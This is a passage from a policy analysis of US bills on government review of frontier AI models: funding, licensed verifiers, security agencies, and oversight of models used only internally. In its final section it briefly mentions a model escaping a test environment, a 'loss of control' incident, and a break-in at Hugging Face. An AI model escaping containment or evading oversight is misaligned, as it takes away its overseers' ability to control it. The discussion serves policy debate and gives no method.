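Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would give the center a legal basis. He introduced it on June 18, 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics' *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. It would authorize $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to provide in a spending bill. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a ceiling that the House Appropriations Committee imposes on such bills.

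The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version offered in committee, keeps testing voluntary and gives the center no regulatory power. It would let the department hire up to 15 technical experts at higher pay. It would also include the center's director in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. These provisions could have helped in June, when officials could leave the center out. The commerce secretary could, but wouldn't have to, study moving the center elsewhere in the department or making it a separate agency there. The center's new legal basis would expire after five years.

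If a company gives the center information, one clause would bar any government from using it to regulate the company's related activities. This would encourage companies to share unfinished models. But if Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, a developer could argue that officials can't base an emergency order on the center's tests of a model the developer supplied voluntarily. Congress would need to state which information officials may use in an emergency.

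Obernolte and Trahan published a much broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4. It runs to 269 pages, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft would give the center $100 million a year for three years and have it license independent organizations to audit developers. Audits would happen twice a year, and the auditors would get some protection from lawsuits, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. For three years, the draft would also override state laws on developing AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing that provision, King reports. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry objections to the audits and data-sharing.

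The two sponsors then wrote the narrower FRONTIER Act. It overrides fewer state laws and moves the licensing of auditors from the center to the new under secretary. It also adds help with cyber weapons to the list of catastrophic risks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) included cyberattacks only if a model carried them out without meaningful human oversight, so it might not have covered a model like Mythos helping a human hacker.

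The FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Interest has continued, though, and 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety on November 19 (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

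### Who should run the review

Building up the civilian center would require the least change. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider it the government's deepest source of AI expertise and the best hope of keeping developers cooperative. Outsiders can also check a civilian office more easily than an intelligence agency. But the center is part of a department whose main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with delaying a profitable product. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have therefore discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department. Industry could also capture the center, because many of the best testers come from a few companies and may want to return. King wants the center to supply the tests while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. That would help keep developers' trust, but officials could again ignore the center's scientists.

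Security agencies have the classified knowledge, secure computers and cleared staff that the center lacks, and can act quickly in a crisis. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects them to gain control by default, because governments will not leave such dangerous abilities in private hands. Leicht takes the security risks seriously but fears the resulting concentration of power. Once officials classify the important findings, the agencies can claim that only they understand the problem, and no outsider can test that claim. An agency that gets every model first could also delay a release by returning its results late, and might want to use the abilities it is judging. The agencies' advantages are strong reasons to let the NSA test models, but not to let it make the final decision alone.

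Licensed private verifiers could pay industry salaries and grow faster than a government office. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire one. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety practices were adequate and report to the company and the government at least every six months. It could lose its license for poor work. Fathom, an organization that advocates independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods, whereas a law that specified the tests would soon be out of date.

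The main objection is that the developer chooses and pays its verifier. King expects developers to avoid firms known for incompetence, but they may also avoid firms known for being strict. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies that depended on fees from banks gave high ratings to many bad mortgage investments. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a license are meant to prevent this, but officials would need their own experts to spot a lenient report. The system would also take time to set up, because the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one was licensed.

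Some people would prefer no pre-release review. They can argue that reviewers can't prove a model safe, that delays help Chinese competitors, and that defenders need the best tools as soon as possible. They can also argue that courts and regulators can punish companies that cause harm, and that thousands of users will find problems a small team missed. These arguments are strongest for models that developers can quickly correct or withdraw. They are much weaker for open-weight models and for help with biological weapons, where developing a vaccine or other defense can take far longer than repairing software.

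The government intervened in June without a review law, so even people who oppose routine reviews have reason to want clear limits on what officials can do in an emergency. California and New York require developers to disclose information about frontier models but don't let regulators stop a release, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. The article favors giving the federal government the power to pause deployment when expected harm exceeds a set level.

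A workable system would probably combine several of these designs. The center could test models, the NSA could handle the classified questions, and private verifiers could examine companies' practices between releases. This would spread power and expertise more widely, but companies might again get conflicting answers from different offices. One official would still have to make each decision and defend it in court.

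### Models that companies use only internally

A review that begins when a company prepares to release a model will miss any model the company uses only internally. Its staff may use such a model for months to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. Executive Order 14409 provides for access only once a developer is about to share a model with trusted partners. But a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it, as happened in July's break-in at Hugging Face.

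The FRONTIER Act would partly close this gap. Large developers would normally send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. Verifiers would examine internal use at the very largest companies, and the secretary could suspend it in an emergency. Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes losing control of a model. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify, but the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company might decide that a brief escape from a test environment didn't count.

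In the three months between summaries, a company could also finish training a model, put thousands of copies to work and build a better one. Congress could instead require notice before a company first gives a new frontier model broad access to its internal systems or lets it run AI research with little supervision. The center could then test the model on the company's own servers, which would avoid moving the weights.

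Developers would have good reason to object to reviews of internal use, which would show officials a company's most valuable research and could slow harmless experiments. The Just Security article defends a pause power partly because regulators would stay out of training and testing and step in only when a company wanted to release a model widely. A narrow trigger for internal reviews would limit the intrusion and delay, but any rule that covers only released models gives a company with a dangerous model a reason to keep it in-house.
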